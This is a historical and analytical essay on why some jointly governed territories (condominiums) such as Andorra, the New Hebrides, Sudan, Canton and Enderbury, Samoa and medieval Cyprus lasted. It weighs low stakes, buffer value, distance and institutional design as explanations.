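# Why some condominiums last: low stakes, buffer value, distance and design

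## What a condominium is and how long the main ones lasted

In international law, a condominium is a territory over which two or more states hold sovereignty jointly, without dividing it into national zones. Condominiums have been rare and most were short-lived, though a few survived for centuries. France and Spain still take turns governing Pheasant Island, an uninhabited islet in the river between them. Austria and Prussia took joint possession of the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein in 1864 and were at war with each other within two years. Some writers attribute the difference to the rules that the partners (the states or lords that share a condominium) agreed on. Others suspect that the lasting condominiums survived because nobody wanted them enough to break the agreement.

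The idea goes back to Roman law, under which several owners could hold undivided shares in one property. Samuels (2008), in *Condominium Arrangements in International Practice*, credits the word to Italian writers on civil law and places the heyday of condominiums between the early nineteenth and the mid-twentieth century, when European governments used joint sovereignty to settle border disputes and rival colonial claims. They generally meant it to be temporary and often turned to it only after negotiation had failed.

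Condominiums have a poor reputation among lawyers. Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer of the twentieth century, saw no obstacle in legal theory to a permanent condominium but doubted its practical use, because states friendly enough to run one would find a simpler solution first. Samuels is more hopeful, arguing that past condominiums failed because governments set them up in haste and thought of sovereignty as indivisible, and that a better-designed one might still work for Jerusalem, Kashmir or the Caspian Sea.

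### Arrangements that resemble a condominium

The New Hebrides, a Pacific archipelago that Britain and France ruled together, came close to being a pure condominium. The 1906 convention (FCDO, 1907) gave the subjects and citizens of both powers equal rights of residence, protection and trade there. Each power kept sovereignty over its own nationals, and neither could exercise separate authority over the islands.

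Trieste falls outside the definition because it was split into separately administered zones. After the Second World War, the peace treaty with Italy made it a Free Territory. Britain and the United States administered the northern zone, and Yugoslavia administered the southern zone, which it promptly absorbed. Samuels discusses Trieste as a hybrid condominium but concedes that the label fits badly. The same objection applies less strongly to Schleswig-Holstein from August 1865, when Prussia and Austria each took one duchy to administer but kept joint title to both.

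A coimperium is joint rule over land that belongs to a third party. Samuels's example is Germany after 1945, which the Allies governed together although it still existed in law and they never acquired its territory. In a protectorate, the local state hands certain powers to an outside protector by agreement and keeps the rest. Samoa between 1889 and 1899 was closer to a joint protectorate than to a condominium, since Germany, Britain and the United States had agreed that the islands would remain independent and neutral. Historians often list it among the condominiums anyway, and it is a useful case of three rivals trying to run one place.

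Andorra is now a co-principality, a sovereign state with two princes as joint heads, but its earlier status is harder to classify. A settlement of 1278 gave the count of Foix, in southern France, and the bishop of Urgell, in Catalonia, equal rights over the Andorran valleys. The count's rights passed to the French crown in 1589 and to the French state after the Revolution, but the bishop's rights never passed to Spain. Samuels calls Andorra a condominium in one footnote but denies in a later one that it strictly was, because France shared it with a bishop rather than another state. French courts also disagreed about its status. One treated Andorrans as foreigners, while another held that France's sovereign rights prevented Andorra from counting as foreign soil.

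A strict legal definition would exclude Andorra and several medieval cases because their partners were lords, bishops and cities. This report includes them because they are informative about how long rivals can share a territory without one of them taking it.

### Fifteen cases

The cases below run from the longest-lived to the shortest, with those still in force counted up to 2026.

| Territory | Partners | Dates | Years | Inhabitants | Main value | How it ended |
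|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andorra | Bishop of Urgell; count of Foix, later France | 1278–1993 | 715 | Yes | Annual tribute from the valleys | Independence, with the co-princes as joint heads of state |
| Maastricht | Prince-bishop of Liège; duke of Brabant, from 1632 the Dutch Republic | 13th century–1794 | About 500 | Yes | Fortified city on the Meuse | French conquest |
| Swiss common bailiwicks | Groups of Swiss cantons | 15th century–1798 | Over 300 | Yes | Revenue | French invasion |
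| Cyprus | Byzantine Empire; the Caliphate | 688–10th century | About 300 | Yes | Taxes, split equally | Byzantine reconquest |
| Moselle and two tributaries | Prussia, later Germany; Luxembourg | 1816– | 210 | None | Border river | In force |
| Pheasant Island | France; Spain | 1856– | 170 | None | Historical memory | In force |
| Gulf of Fonseca | El Salvador; Honduras; Nicaragua | 1917– | 109 | None | Fish, minerals, naval position | In force |
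| Moresnet | Prussia, later Germany; the Netherlands, from 1830 Belgium | 1816–1919 | 103 | Fewer than 500 natives, and a larger number of incoming workers | Zinc mine | Germany annexed it in 1915; the Treaty of Versailles awarded it to Belgium |
| New Hebrides | Britain; France | 1906–1980 | 74 | Yes | Trade, and keeping other powers out | Independence as Vanuatu |
| Sudan | Britain; Egypt | 1899–1956 | 57 | 8.1 million (1951) | Control of the upper Nile; later cotton | Independence |
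| Itaipú (Paraná River) | Brazil; Paraguay | 1973– | 53 | None | Hydroelectric power | In force |
| Canton and Enderbury | Britain; United States | 1939–1979 | 40 | Very few | Landing strips, phosphate | Became part of Kiribati |
| Sakhalin | Russia; Japan | 1855–1875 | 20 | Yes | Position between the two empires | Japan ceded its share by treaty |
| Samoa | Germany; Britain; United States | 1889–1899 | 10 | Yes | Shipping and naval use | The powers ended joint rule and divided the islands |
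| Schleswig-Holstein | Austria; Prussia | 1864–1866 | 2 | Yes | Settled duchies bordering Prussia | Prussia took both after defeating Austria |

Some of these dates are open to dispute. Popular accounts trace the sharing of Pheasant Island to 1659, when France and Spain negotiated a peace there, and *The island that switches countries every six months* (Bockman, BBC) says the two countries have alternated control for more than 350 years. The legal record begins later, with the boundary treaty of 2 December 1856, in which France and Spain agreed to hold the island undivided. Its Spanish text is in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Tratado de limites entre Espana y Francia desde la embocadura del Bidasoa* (1979). The six-month turns began under a convention of 27 March 1901, according to *世界唯一の「交代式」コンドミニウムとしての会議島* (Nakatani, 2022), a Japanese study of the island as the world's only rotating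 condominium.

Nakatani leaves open whether joint rule of Sakhalin began in 1855 or 1867. The three states around the Gulf of Fonseca inherited it undivided from Spain, so the choice of a starting year is partly arbitrary. The Central American Court of Justice declared the gulf their common property in 1917, except for a three-mile strip along each state's coast, and the International Court of Justice upheld joint sovereignty in 1992. Moresnet stopped functioning as a shared territory when Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, five years before its formal end.

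Eleven of the fifteen condominiums have ended. Sharing ended in Cyprus, Moresnet and Schleswig-Holstein when one partner seized the whole territory. French armies ended Maastricht's dual lordship and the shared rule of the Swiss bailiwicks. Four territories became independent or joined a new state, and the partners in Samoa and Sakhalin negotiated an end to their arrangements. A condominium could also end by sale, as when Lübeck sold its rights in the town of Bergedorf to its partner Hamburg in 1868.

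Nobody lives in any of the four condominiums still in force. Some inhabited territories are also shared today, but their status is unsettled. Abyei, with about 124,000 people, in effect became a condominium of Sudan and South Sudan when South Sudan gained independence in 2011. Benin and Burkina Faso jointly administer Koalou, with about 5,000 people, until they can agree on who owns it.

Samuels distinguishes frontier condominiums, which border the states that govern them, from colonial condominiums, which lie far from those states. The frontier kind has produced the longest-lasting cases. The Moselle and Pheasant Island have lasted 210 and 170 years, and even Moresnet lasted longer than the New Hebrides, the longest colonial case. Colonial condominiums could hardly outlast the empires that held them. Samuels nevertheless concludes that frontier condominiums have generally been shorter-lived,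 because border crossings, currency and citizenship cause friction, but the example given is Andorra, which lasted seven centuries.

### What durability can mean

The table measures durability as the number of years from the start of joint sovereignty to its end, which is how long the treaty or title formally stayed in force. It does not show whether the partners refrained from seizing the territory or fighting over it, or whether the people living there had a decent government.

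Partners can evidently keep the peace over a shared territory while fighting elsewhere. In 688 the Byzantine emperor Justinian II and the caliph Abd al-Malik agreed to divide the taxes of Cyprus equally, and the arrangement lasted some three hundred years while their two states fought almost constantly on the mainland. A condominium can also end despite benefiting its residents. Germany annexed Moresnet even though its residents enjoyed low taxes and cheap goods and its natives escaped military service in both neighbouring states.

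### Sudan: shared in law, British in practice

A condominium can also survive in form without any real sharing, as it did in Sudan. In 1898 an Anglo-Egyptian army overthrew the Mahdist State, the religious regime that had driven Egypt out of the country thirteen years earlier. Britain had occupied Egypt since 1882. Daly (1983) explains in *The Development of the Governor-Generalship of the Sudan, 1899–1934* that Britain was unwilling either to annex Sudan or to let Egypt reabsorb it. Britain's claim rested on Egypt's older one, and annexation would have drawn protests from France and other powers. A condominium avoided both difficulties.

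The two governments signed the agreement in Cairo on 19 January 1899. Its opening articles, printed in *The Condominium Agreements of 1899*, required the British and Egyptian flags to fly together and gave supreme military and civil command to one officer, the Governor-General. The khedive, Egypt's ruler, appointed him by decree, but only on Britain's recommendation, and could dismiss him only with Britain's consent.

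The later articles, reproduced in Qatar Digital Library's *Printed papers on the political situation and military policy in Egypt* (1923), also favoured Britain. The Governor-General could make law by proclamation and had only to notify the British agent in Cairo and the head of Egypt's council of ministers. Egyptian laws had no force in Sudan unless he proclaimed them. Foreign consuls in Sudan needed only the British government's permission. Egypt did, however, obtain duty-free entry for its goods into Sudan.

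Samuels recounts that five months before the signing, the British government instructed Lord Cromer, its consul-general in Cairo, to tell Egypt's leaders that Britain had the predominant voice in Sudanese affairs and expected them to follow its advice. The first three governors were Britons who also commanded the Egyptian army. Country Studies concludes that the Governor-General ran the country as if it were a colony. Daly writes that Britain managed the administration and Egypt paid for it.

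After an assassin killed the Governor-General, Lee Stack, in Cairo in 1924, Britain ordered Egyptian troops and officials out of Sudan. The condominium remained in force for another 31 years. Judged only by how long the condominium lasted, those decades would count as a success for joint sovereignty.

Even the legal title was open to doubt. The khedive was still formally a vassal of the Ottoman sultan in 1899. A memorandum in a British file of the 1920s (Qatar Digital Library, *Egypt*) therefore argued that his signature was not an act of external sovereignty and only arranged the internal administration of land the sultan had assigned to him.

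Sudan's administration built railways, a new port and a large irrigated cotton scheme, but it concentrated investment around Khartoum and the Blue Nile. For decades it also ran the three southern provinces separately from the north. Samuels reports the criticism that the condominium fostered the sectarian politics of independent Sudan and left the country poorer than almost any other British possession in Africa. Because Egypt took almost no part in governing, this criticism applies more to British colonial rule than to shared sovereignty.

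Sudan's 57 years are therefore weak evidence that partners can share something valuable. Britain already controlled the country, so seizing it would have added little beyond sole title. Dominance by one partner doesn't reliably make a condominium last, either. Austria-Hungary occupied and administered Bosnia-Herzegovina from 1879 while the Ottoman sultan nominally kept his sovereign rights, then annexed it in 1908.

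### Competing explanations

Low stakes, buffer value, design and distance could each help explain why some condominiums lasted. On the low-stakes view, they last because what each partner would gain by holding the whole territory instead of its share (the stakes) is small compared with the trade, alliance or peace it would lose elsewhere by seizing it. On the buffer view, the partners value sharing the territory because it keeps them apart or keeps a third power out. Those who favour design credit rules such as rotation (taking turns at governing or collecting revenue), a neutral judge, or a clear division of offices and costs. Samuels adds distance, arguing that partners far from a territory leave its people more room to govern themselves. A sceptic can answer all four by pointing to a selection effect, since the long-lived condominiums that historians study may be a poor sample and may,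 in particular, leave out cases where rivals judged sharing too dangerous to try.

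## The view that they last because little is at stake

The simplest explanation for a long-lived condominium is that neither partner wants the territory enough to take it. A partner that took it would have to garrison and administer all of it, and would give the other a grievance that could affect trade, an alliance or a border elsewhere. If the territory offers little in return, neither government has a reason to start that quarrel, however badly the joint administration runs. Officials can go on neglecting the place for a very long time.

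The argument is stronger for remote territories, which are worth less to a government because they are expensive to settle, tax and defend. Ministers in the capital also seldom have to think about them.

The condition behind this argument can be called mutual irrelevance: the stakes are small for both partners beside the cost of breach, which is what a partner would lose outside the territory by seizing it. Write *G* for a partner's stakes and *C* for its cost of breach. Mutual irrelevance requires *G* to be much smaller than *C* for each partner separately. Indifference on one side isn't enough, because the other side can still seize the territory. The territory doesn't have to be worthless, either. *G* is also small when sharing already gives each partner nearly all the use it wants, and a fairly large *G* will do if the partners have a great deal to lose elsewhere. (Shrinking the prize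 also shrinks what the partners get from continuing to share, a complication that formal models bring out.)

This view becomes circular if the only evidence of low stakes is that nobody seized the territory. A fair test needs separate evidence, such as how officials valued the territory, what their governments spent on it and what they did when its value rose. If the view is right, condominiums should survive poor rules, and they should usually end because the partners walk away rather than because one of them takes everything. If distance also matters, remote condominiums should outlast those on the partners' own borders.

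### Canton and Enderbury

Canton and Enderbury are coral atolls in the central Pacific, about 3,000 kilometres south of Hawaii. *Agreement over Canton and Enderbury Islands* (Reeves, 1939) traces the rival claims to guano, the seabird droppings that nineteenth-century farmers bought as fertiliser. An 1856 law allowed American citizens to claim unoccupied islands with guano deposits, and the United States extended its jurisdiction to Enderbury in 1859 and to Canton in 1860. The American diggers later left. A London company worked both islands in the 1880s but gave up within a few years. Britain then counted them among its Phoenix Islands, but never settled Canton.

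Aviation revived the dispute because Canton lay roughly halfway between Hawaii and Fiji, and seaplanes could land on its lagoon and ordinary aircraft on its flat rim. *The Kamehameha / Kiribati Connection* (Ferris, 1985), a University of Hawaii study of the young Hawaiians whom the United States sent to occupy such islands, calls the contest "a friendly tussle with comic opera overtones". In 1936 a British party put up a sign claiming Canton for Edward VIII, and after he abdicated another party had to replace it with one for George VI. According to *The American Equatorial and Phoenix Islands*, a history by the aircraft-recovery group TIGHAR, a British cruiser that toured the Phoenix Islands in February 1937 to post placards spent about an hour or less at each island.

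That June, American and New Zealand scientists came to Canton to watch a solar eclipse. According to a later story, the New Zealanders' warship fired across the bow of the American one in a dispute over the best anchorage, but Reeves, writing two years after the eclipse, reported no dispute. When seven Americans landed in March 1938 to occupy Canton, they found two British radio and weather men already there, who are said to have offered them beer.

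Diplomats took the matter seriously. The US State Department's *Conflicting American and British claims to various islands in the Pacific Ocean* lists fifteen papers on it from 1939 alone. On 6 April 1939 the two governments exchanged identical notes containing seven clauses, all of which Reeves reprinted. They agreed to control both islands jointly "without prejudice to their respective claims", so neither gave up its own title or recognised the other's. One American and one British official would administer the islands, and the governments would consult on the details as needed.

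Only airlines incorporated in the United States or the British Commonwealth could run scheduled services there. An American company could build an airport on Canton, as long as British aircraft received equal facilities for an agreed fee. An arbitrator would settle any dispute over fees or conditions of use. Any other use of the islands required the consent of both governments. Joint control would last fifty years and then continue until both governments agreed to change or end it.

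These notes set aside the question of sovereignty instead of creating joint sovereignty, so Canton and Enderbury were a condominium only in a loose sense. Reeves thought it sensible to avoid the question, since arguing over title might have delayed commercial flying.

The partners' interests were also closer than Samuels suggests. Samuels writes that the United States wanted landing strips while Britain was interested mainly in phosphate, and cites Reeves's article for both points. But Reeves treated guano as a finished business and described the islands as having "value for one purpose only", which was aviation. The notes fit that description, since Britain obtained equal use of the airport and asked for no mineral rights. Both partners therefore wanted an airport, which they could share. Once British aircraft had equal access to the runway, sole ownership would have added little for either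 side, even though the island was becoming more valuable.

Canton's value peaked during the Second World War. The United States built airfields there, tens of thousands of its troops passed through, and Japanese submarines shelled the island. Neither partner tried to take sole title. The Americans could already use Canton as much as they needed, and the British were fighting alongside them. After the war, airliners refuelled there until long-range jets made the stop unnecessary. Pan American, the last airline to stop there, left in 1965, and the island was then used only for tracking spacecraft and missiles.

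Ferris writes that joint control ended after the US Defense Department decided on 19 March 1979 that it no longer needed Canton. Air Force staff left shortly before 12 July, when Britain's Gilbert Islands colony became independent as Kiribati. In a treaty signed that September, the United States recognised Kiribati's sovereignty over Canton, Enderbury and twelve other islands. Senators John East and Jesse Helms tried to have this treaty and similar ones covering other Pacific islands amended or renegotiated, and the Senate did not approve the Kiribati treaty until 1983.

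The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, answered them in a letter, writing that the military installations on the islands had become too costly and no longer met requirements, and that rejecting the treaty would seriously irritate the Pacific allies of the United States. In effect, Weinberger compared *G* with *C* and found *G* close to zero.

Another official, Powell Moore of the State Department, told the Senate that the American claims had little legal basis or practical value. Moore was arguing for ratification, so he had a motive to play them down. Ferris objects that the United States had governed Canton and Enderbury, since President Franklin Roosevelt placed them under the Interior Department in 1938 and sent colonists. The treaty also preserved one American interest, as it bars Kiribati from letting a third country use the American-built facilities on Canton, Enderbury and a neighbouring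 island for military purposes without American consent.

Samuels cites Canton in a footnote as an example of colonial condominiums that "offer no real guidance" because the powers were not interested in governing the territory. That judgement is reasonable for a lawyer designing a condominium for Jerusalem, but it doesn't justify leaving Canton out of an inquiry into why condominiums last. Lack of interest is one of the suspected causes, and leaving out such cases would make good rules look more important than they were. Canton fits the low-stakes view well, but it was an easy test because there was hardly anyone to govern and the two partners were close allies for most of its forty years.

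### The New Hebrides

The New Hebrides are a harder test, because people lived there, including settlers from both partner countries. *New Hebrides Condominium*, a British official brief from about 1979, describes the three administrations that the 1906 convention and a fuller protocol of 1914 produced. The British and French national services each answered to a Resident Commissioner and ran their own hospitals, schools, police and cooperatives. The two commissioners jointly ran the third administration, which handled the post, public works, customs, the treasury, radio and civil aviation.

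The police forces reported to separate British and French commandants, wore different uniforms and alternated duties. The condominium, which cynics called the Pandemonium, also had two currencies, two prison systems and two sets of immigration rules. Visitors could choose which immigration rules to enter under, and islanders could choose between English and French law for a trial. Clerks had to translate each document for the other side and then translate the reply.

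The Joint Court was supposed to hold the system together. It had a British judge, a French judge and a neutral president appointed by the king of Spain. Spain abolished its monarchy in 1931, and the post of president lapsed when the last one retired in 1939. The court then had no neutral member for the last 41 of the condominium's 74 years.

The islanders fared worst. They owed allegiance to neither power and were officially stateless, so to travel abroad they needed a document signed by both commissioners. They had no elected assembly until 1975. Britain and France began to merge their services only in January 1979, when they set up a single public service, and the islands became independent eighteen months later.

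This record supports the low-stakes view. If good rules kept condominiums going, one this clumsy should have broken down early. Britain and France also had chances to end it in their own favour. Settlers on both sides petitioned for one power or the other to take over, and within a few decades French residents outnumbered British ones by two to one. In 1902, during the negotiations that led to the condominium, the Australian government had backed a settlement on the island of Santo to strengthen Britain's position. The islands mattered a good deal to settlers and to Australia, and much less to London and Paris.

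Britain's best opportunity came in 1940, when Germany defeated France. Seizing the French half of the administration would have gained Britain the rest of a scattered archipelago, but it would have alienated the French forces that Britain hoped would go on fighting, so *G* was small and *C* was very large. The two governments had signed the protocol of 1914 on 6 August, two days after Britain entered the First World War on France's side, and they remained allies for most of the condominium's life.

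The alliance makes the case harder to interpret, because the islands' low value and the value of the friendship would each have kept Britain and France from quarrelling over them. We cannot tell from the New Hebrides alone which mattered more. Both countries considered the islands worth some money and effort, though not a fight with each other. Both paid for a full colonial service for 74 years, partly to keep other powers out.

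The rules may also have been better at preventing either partner from seizing control than at governing. Two equal police forces and a matching set of officials on each side are wasteful, but they make it hard for one partner to take over gradually, as Britain did in Sudan, where it controlled nearly every important post. Low stakes therefore cannot fully explain why the arrangement lasted 74 years.

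Samuels judges the same institutions much more favourably, calling the condominium notable for its longevity and for how well it incorporated local traditions. Samuels draws three lessons from it: distant rulers leave local people more room to govern themselves, joint laws and taxes strengthen the relationship with the ruling powers, and an active presence by both partners keeps them in balance.

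The first lesson fits the New Hebrides badly, since their people were stateless and had no elected assembly for the first 69 years. The second is half right, because customs and the treasury were joint but the 1914 protocol created two separate legal systems. The third is the most convincing, and it counts against the idea that the partners merely neglected the islands. Samuels describes British and French agents posted on various islands, with joint control over their regions and equal contributions to a common fund, so neither government could have expanded its role without the other noticing.

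### Whether distance helps

Samuels's first lesson is part of the broader claim that distance helped colonial condominiums outlast frontier ones. The lifespans of the cases in Samuels's article provide a rough check of this claim, but the result depends on which cases are counted. Samuels doubts that Andorra and Samoa were condominiums in the strict sense. Schleswig-Holstein bordered only one of its partners, but Samuels uses it to illustrate the difficulties of frontier condominiums. Sudan bordered Egypt but was far from Britain, so it is not in the table.

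| Cases counted | Median life, frontier | Median life, colonial |
|---|---|---|
| All land cases: Andorra, Moresnet, Sakhalin and Schleswig-Holstein against the New Hebrides, Canton and Samoa | 61.5 years | 40 years |
| The same without Andorra and Samoa | 20 years | 57 years |
| The same without Andorra and Samoa, but with the Gulf of Fonseca and the Prussian-Dutch frontier streams | 103 years | 57 years |

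Samuels's claim holds only in the middle row, which is based on five cases. Adding or removing one or two cases reverses the result, so these lifespans are not good evidence that distance makes condominiums last longer.

Colonial condominiums had to end when the empires did, so their lifespans are not a clean measure of the effect of distance. The New Hebrides condominium lasted longer than Canton's mainly because Britain and France set it up earlier.

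Prussia took Schleswig-Holstein and Germany annexed Moresnet, and both territories bordered the state that seized them. No partner took everything in any of the colonial cases. Distance may therefore reduce the risk of seizure, even if it does little to prolong a condominium. An army next door can occupy a small territory in passing, as the German army did with Moresnet on its way into Belgium, whereas taking a Pacific archipelago from another naval power requires a separate decision and an expedition.

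Samoa shows how little protection remoteness gives. The islands were very far from Berlin, London and Washington, yet all three governments cared about them. The United States had acquired a fuelling station at Pago Pago, on Tutuila, in 1878, and Germany wanted concessions at Apia, on Upolu. In March 1889, during a Samoan civil war, American and German warships were facing each other in Apia's harbour when a cyclone wrecked both squadrons and killed well over a hundred sailors. The three powers made their agreement in Berlin that June.

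The agreement restored a king whom the Samoans had chosen in 1881. Samuels describes a tribunal with members from all three powers that decided disputes over the islands' government by simple majority. Majority voting avoids deadlock but lets two partners outvote the third. In 1898 a dispute over the royal succession turned into another war. Germany supported one claimant, Mata'afa Iosefo, while British and American forces fought for the other, Tanumafili. The fighting killed or wounded about 150 people, most of them on Mata'afa's side.

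The powers then divided the islands under the conventions of 1899. Germany received the larger western islands, including Upolu and Savai'i, and governed them until New Zealand occupied them in 1914. The United States received only the islands east of longitude 171° west, which are now American Samoa, so Samuels is mistaken in writing that the conventions gave it control of Samoa. Britain withdrew its claim in exchange for German concessions in the Solomon Islands.

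Samuels blames the failure on uncertainty about who held sovereignty and authority. But the Canton notes left sovereignty just as uncertain, and that arrangement lasted forty years without a crisis. The difference more plausibly lies in what the partners wanted and in their relations with each other. British and American airlines could share a runway, whereas rival navies each wanted a harbour they could deny to the others. Samoa also had its own politics, and a quarrel among Samoans could draw the powers in on opposite sides. This could not happen on Canton, an atoll with no native population.

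All this is consistent with the low-stakes view, because the stakes in Samoa were never low. Samoa does show that a remote place can be important. Pacific islands were often valuable because they were remote, since ships needed coal and aircraft needed fuel in mid-ocean. Reeves remarked in 1939 that islands once hardly distinguishable from "fly-specks upon the map" had become stepping stones between continents. Reeves also thought that joint control had served the United States poorly before, citing Samoa and the Oregon country in north-western America. Britain and the United States occupied Oregon jointly from 1818 until they partitioned it in 1846, by which time American settlers were arriving in large numbers.

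Samuels's explanation of why distance should help is doubtful too. If distance helped by leaving local people more room to govern themselves, the colonial condominiums should have had stronger local institutions than the European ones, but Samuels's own examples suggest the opposite. Andorra, between France and Spain, had a representative council from 1419. Moresnet, between Prussia and Belgium, acquired a mayor and a municipal council, although the two royal commissioners appointed the mayor. The people of the New Hebrides, on the other side of the world from both partners, had neither a vote nor a nationality for most of the condominium's life.

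### Border rivers and streams

Rivers and streams are a better test of the low-stakes view, because distance is not a factor. Samuels observes that shared waters require less delicate cooperation than shared land, since states are usually concerned only with access and resources. In a border treaty of 26 June 1816, Prussia and the Netherlands agreed that wherever a brook, stream or river formed the boundary, it would belong to both. Neither could alter its course or banks, or let anyone draw water from it, without the other's consent. They would sell the fish at public auction and share the proceeds.

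The only dispute Samuels reports involved a miller on the German side who drew water from a border stream, returned what the mill did not use, and applied to register the right to do so under German water law. The district committee refused because Prussia and the Netherlands owned the stream jointly. On appeal, the Supreme Administrative Court confirmed that each state's jurisdiction limited the other's, so neither could legislate for the stream alone. Prussia could not make agreements with other countries about such streams either.

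Samuels places this case soon after the treaty took effect, but cites a digest of decisions from 1931 and 1932. The later date makes the case more interesting because it means that a German court still enforced joint ownership against a German applicant more than a century after the treaty, and after a world war. The judges probably faced little pressure to rule otherwise, since the case concerned only one miller's water.

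The same treaty of 1816 created the condominium of Moresnet, which had a zinc mine. The same two states therefore shared a mine and some streams under one agreement, and Moresnet ended in annexation while the streams caused no trouble. The difference in partners may explain this better than the zinc does, because Belgium replaced the Netherlands as Prussia's partner in Moresnet after 1830, and in 1914 Germany invaded Belgium but left the Netherlands alone. The mine was also exhausted by then.

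The Moselle and its two tributaries came under joint ownership in the same year, when the Dutch king was also grand duke of Luxembourg, and the arrangement is still in force after 210 years. Low stakes can explain why nobody has fought over the Moselle itself, and why two governments with good reason to be bitter in 1945 saw no need to redraw the border in midstream. The river is useful to both sides as a boundary and a waterway, and neither would gain much by owning the far half of the water. But low stakes don't explain how joint ownership survived the two world wars, when Germany occupied all of Luxembourg, including its side of the river. It survived because Germany lost those wars and Luxembourg recovered its independence.

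Some shared waters matter so little that joint ownership has no visible effect. Samuels mentions the Baie du Figuier, a bay between France and Spain that the two countries declared a condominium in 1879. The declaration changed neither the status of the waters nor what either state did there. A condominium like that can last indefinitely, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how rivals manage to share something they both use.

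### Antarctica

Antarctica is the largest place where people have attributed cooperation to inaccessibility. In May 1938 the United Press Association's *Status of Pacific Islands* passed on a report from Washington that Britain and the United States were close to agreeing on joint jurisdiction over Canton and Enderbury, and intended to extend the talks to Antarctica eventually. In a separate comment in the same issue of the *American Journal of International Law*, Reeves wrote that an international administration for Antarctica might once have been possible, "but that time is long past". States were already claiming the continent in wedges that met at the South Pole, and Reeves urged the United States to claim one of its own.

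Reeves was wrong about how much time was left. In 1959 twelve states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and all seven countries with territorial claims, signed the Antarctic Treaty. Antarctica is not a condominium, because the parties do not hold sovereignty together, but like the Canton notes the treaty leaves every claim unchanged and lets the parties use the territory in the meantime. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, bans military bases and manoeuvres, and guarantees freedom of scientific research. A 1991 protocol prohibits mining. Both agreements are still in force in 2026, and the seven claims still formally exist.

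Inaccessibility can be only part of the reason, because Antarctica was even harder to reach in the 1930s, when governments were busy dividing it up. The ice made it easier to put the claims aside. No claimant could settle or mine the interior, so none gave up much by agreeing to wait. But whaling fleets could reach the surrounding seas, and the catch was worth money. Reeves defended the division into wedges partly because he thought it would help to regulate whaling.

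## The view that they last as buffers and neutral ground

In 1959 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted the other to build military bases in Antarctica, and the Antarctic Treaty's ban on them protected both without either having to occupy the continent. A state can have little use for a territory and still care a great deal about keeping a rival from controlling it. On the buffer view, some condominiums lasted for this reason, since each partner preferred sharing the territory to seeing the other control it alone.

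The low-stakes view implies that partners will pay little attention to what they share, whereas partners who share a buffer should watch it closely. Let *u* be the value of owning the whole territory, and *d* the harm a partner suffers if its rival controls it alone. Suppose sharing gives each partner half of *u* and spares both *d*. A partner that seizes the territory then gains only *u*/2, while the other loses *u*/2 + *d*. If *u* and *d* are both small, neither government has much reason to care. If *u* is small and *d* is large, seizure still gains little, but it gives the other side a strong reason to fight.

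A large *d* is also dangerous. A partner that expects its rival to seize the territory will end up with either *u* or −*d*, rather than the whole or a half, so moving first is worth *u* + *d*. If *u* is 2 and *d* is 10, seizure is worth 1 to a partner that trusts its rival and 12 to one that expects to lose the territory, before subtracting the cost of breach. Sharing a buffer is therefore safe only while each side expects the other to keep the bargain.

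The idea may be very old. Samuels traces the first recorded condominium to the thirteenth century BC, when Egypt and the Hittite empire made peace after fighting over Syria. Their kings agreed not to try to conquer each other, to help each other against any third party and to cooperate in subduing rebellious subjects. But nobody knows which territory they shared or how they governed it, so the treaty is better evidence of an alliance than of joint rule. Much more is known about Cyprus.

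### Cyprus between two empires

Cyprus was valuable long before anyone shared it. Panayides and Jacobs write in *Introduction to Cyprus Between the Sixth and Eighth Centuries* that the island exported grain, oil, wine and probably copper, and that from 536 it helped supply the imperial troops on the Thracian frontier. Heraclius launched his revolt against the emperor Phocas by way of Cyprus in 609 or 610, and the island later served as a base for campaigns against Persia. When Arab armies conquered Syria and Egypt, Cyprus became a Byzantine outpost about a hundred kilometres from the enemy's coast.

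Mu'awiya, the Arab governor of Syria and later caliph, raided Cyprus in 649 and again within a few years. Lynch (2016), in *Cyprus and Its Legal and Historiographical Significance in Early Islamic History*, translates an account of the peace terms by the ninth-century historian al-Baladhuri. The Cypriots agreed to pay the Muslims 7,200 dinars a year, made a similar agreement with the Byzantines, and insisted that the Muslims let them go on paying both. In return, they promised to stay out of the fighting and to report Byzantine movements. Al-Baladhuri adds that Mu'awiya built a town on the island and stationed a garrison there, which his son withdrew in the early 680s.

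The agreement between the two empires came a few years later. Caliph Abd al-Malik was fighting a civil war and was in no position to fight Byzantium as well. Byzantine-backed raiders called the Mardaites were operating in Lebanon. Zavagno (2013), in *Two hegemonies, one island*, quotes the terms from the Byzantine chronicler Theophanes. The emperor Justinian II would remove most of the Mardaites, the caliph would pay him a daily tribute of gold, a horse and a slave, and the two rulers would divide equally the taxes of Cyprus, Armenia and Iberia (in the southern Caucasus). Popular accounts date the treaty to 688, but Lynch puts it in 685 and Zavagno between 686 and 688. The Arabic sources treat it as a renewal of Mu'awiya's original bargain with the islanders.

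The two rulers also agreed to share Armenia's taxes under the same treaty. Arab armies regained control of Armenia in the 690s, and by the early eighth century it was a province of the caliphate, whereas the sharing in Cyprus lasted until the 960s. An equal division of revenue was evidently not enough to keep a territory shared. An army could march into Armenia, but holding Cyprus required a fleet, and a garrison was not worth keeping where the enemy's fleet could cut it off.

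The arrangement in Cyprus survived repeated violations. Justinian broke the peace in 691 or 692 and tried to move the island's population elsewhere. In the 740s Caliph al-Walid II suspected some Cypriots of disloyalty and deported many of them to Syria, but his successor let them return. Under Harun al-Rashid, Arab fleets raided Cyprus around 790 and again in 806. In the later ninth century the emperor Basil I took the whole island and governed it as a Byzantine province for about seven years. Sharing then resumed, so the "three hundred years" of joint rule were interrupted at least once.

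Both sides nevertheless went on treating the agreement as binding. Around 790 Abd al-Malik ibn Salih, the caliph's governor on the Syrian frontier, accused the Cypriots of breaking it and asked eight prominent jurists whether he could make war on them. Lynch reconstructs the debate from their letters, which the scholar Abu Ubayd found in the governor's records. One jurist favoured harsh punishment. Three advised clearing the island and letting its people move to either Byzantine or Muslim territory. The others advised keeping the agreement, because there was too little evidence that the whole population had conspired against the Muslims. Abu Ubayd agreed, writing that the public should not answer for the offences of a few. The governor seems to have accepted this advice.

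The Byzantines, too, were still appealing to the agreement more than two centuries after it was made. In 911, after Cypriots had helped a Byzantine fleet, an Arab admiral ravaged Cyprus for four months. Nicholas Mystikos, the patriarch of Constantinople, wrote to Caliph al-Muqtadir to protest. Gusarova (2021) shows that he made a legal argument, urging the caliph to respect the agreement and to have the attacks examined under Byzantine or Islamic law.

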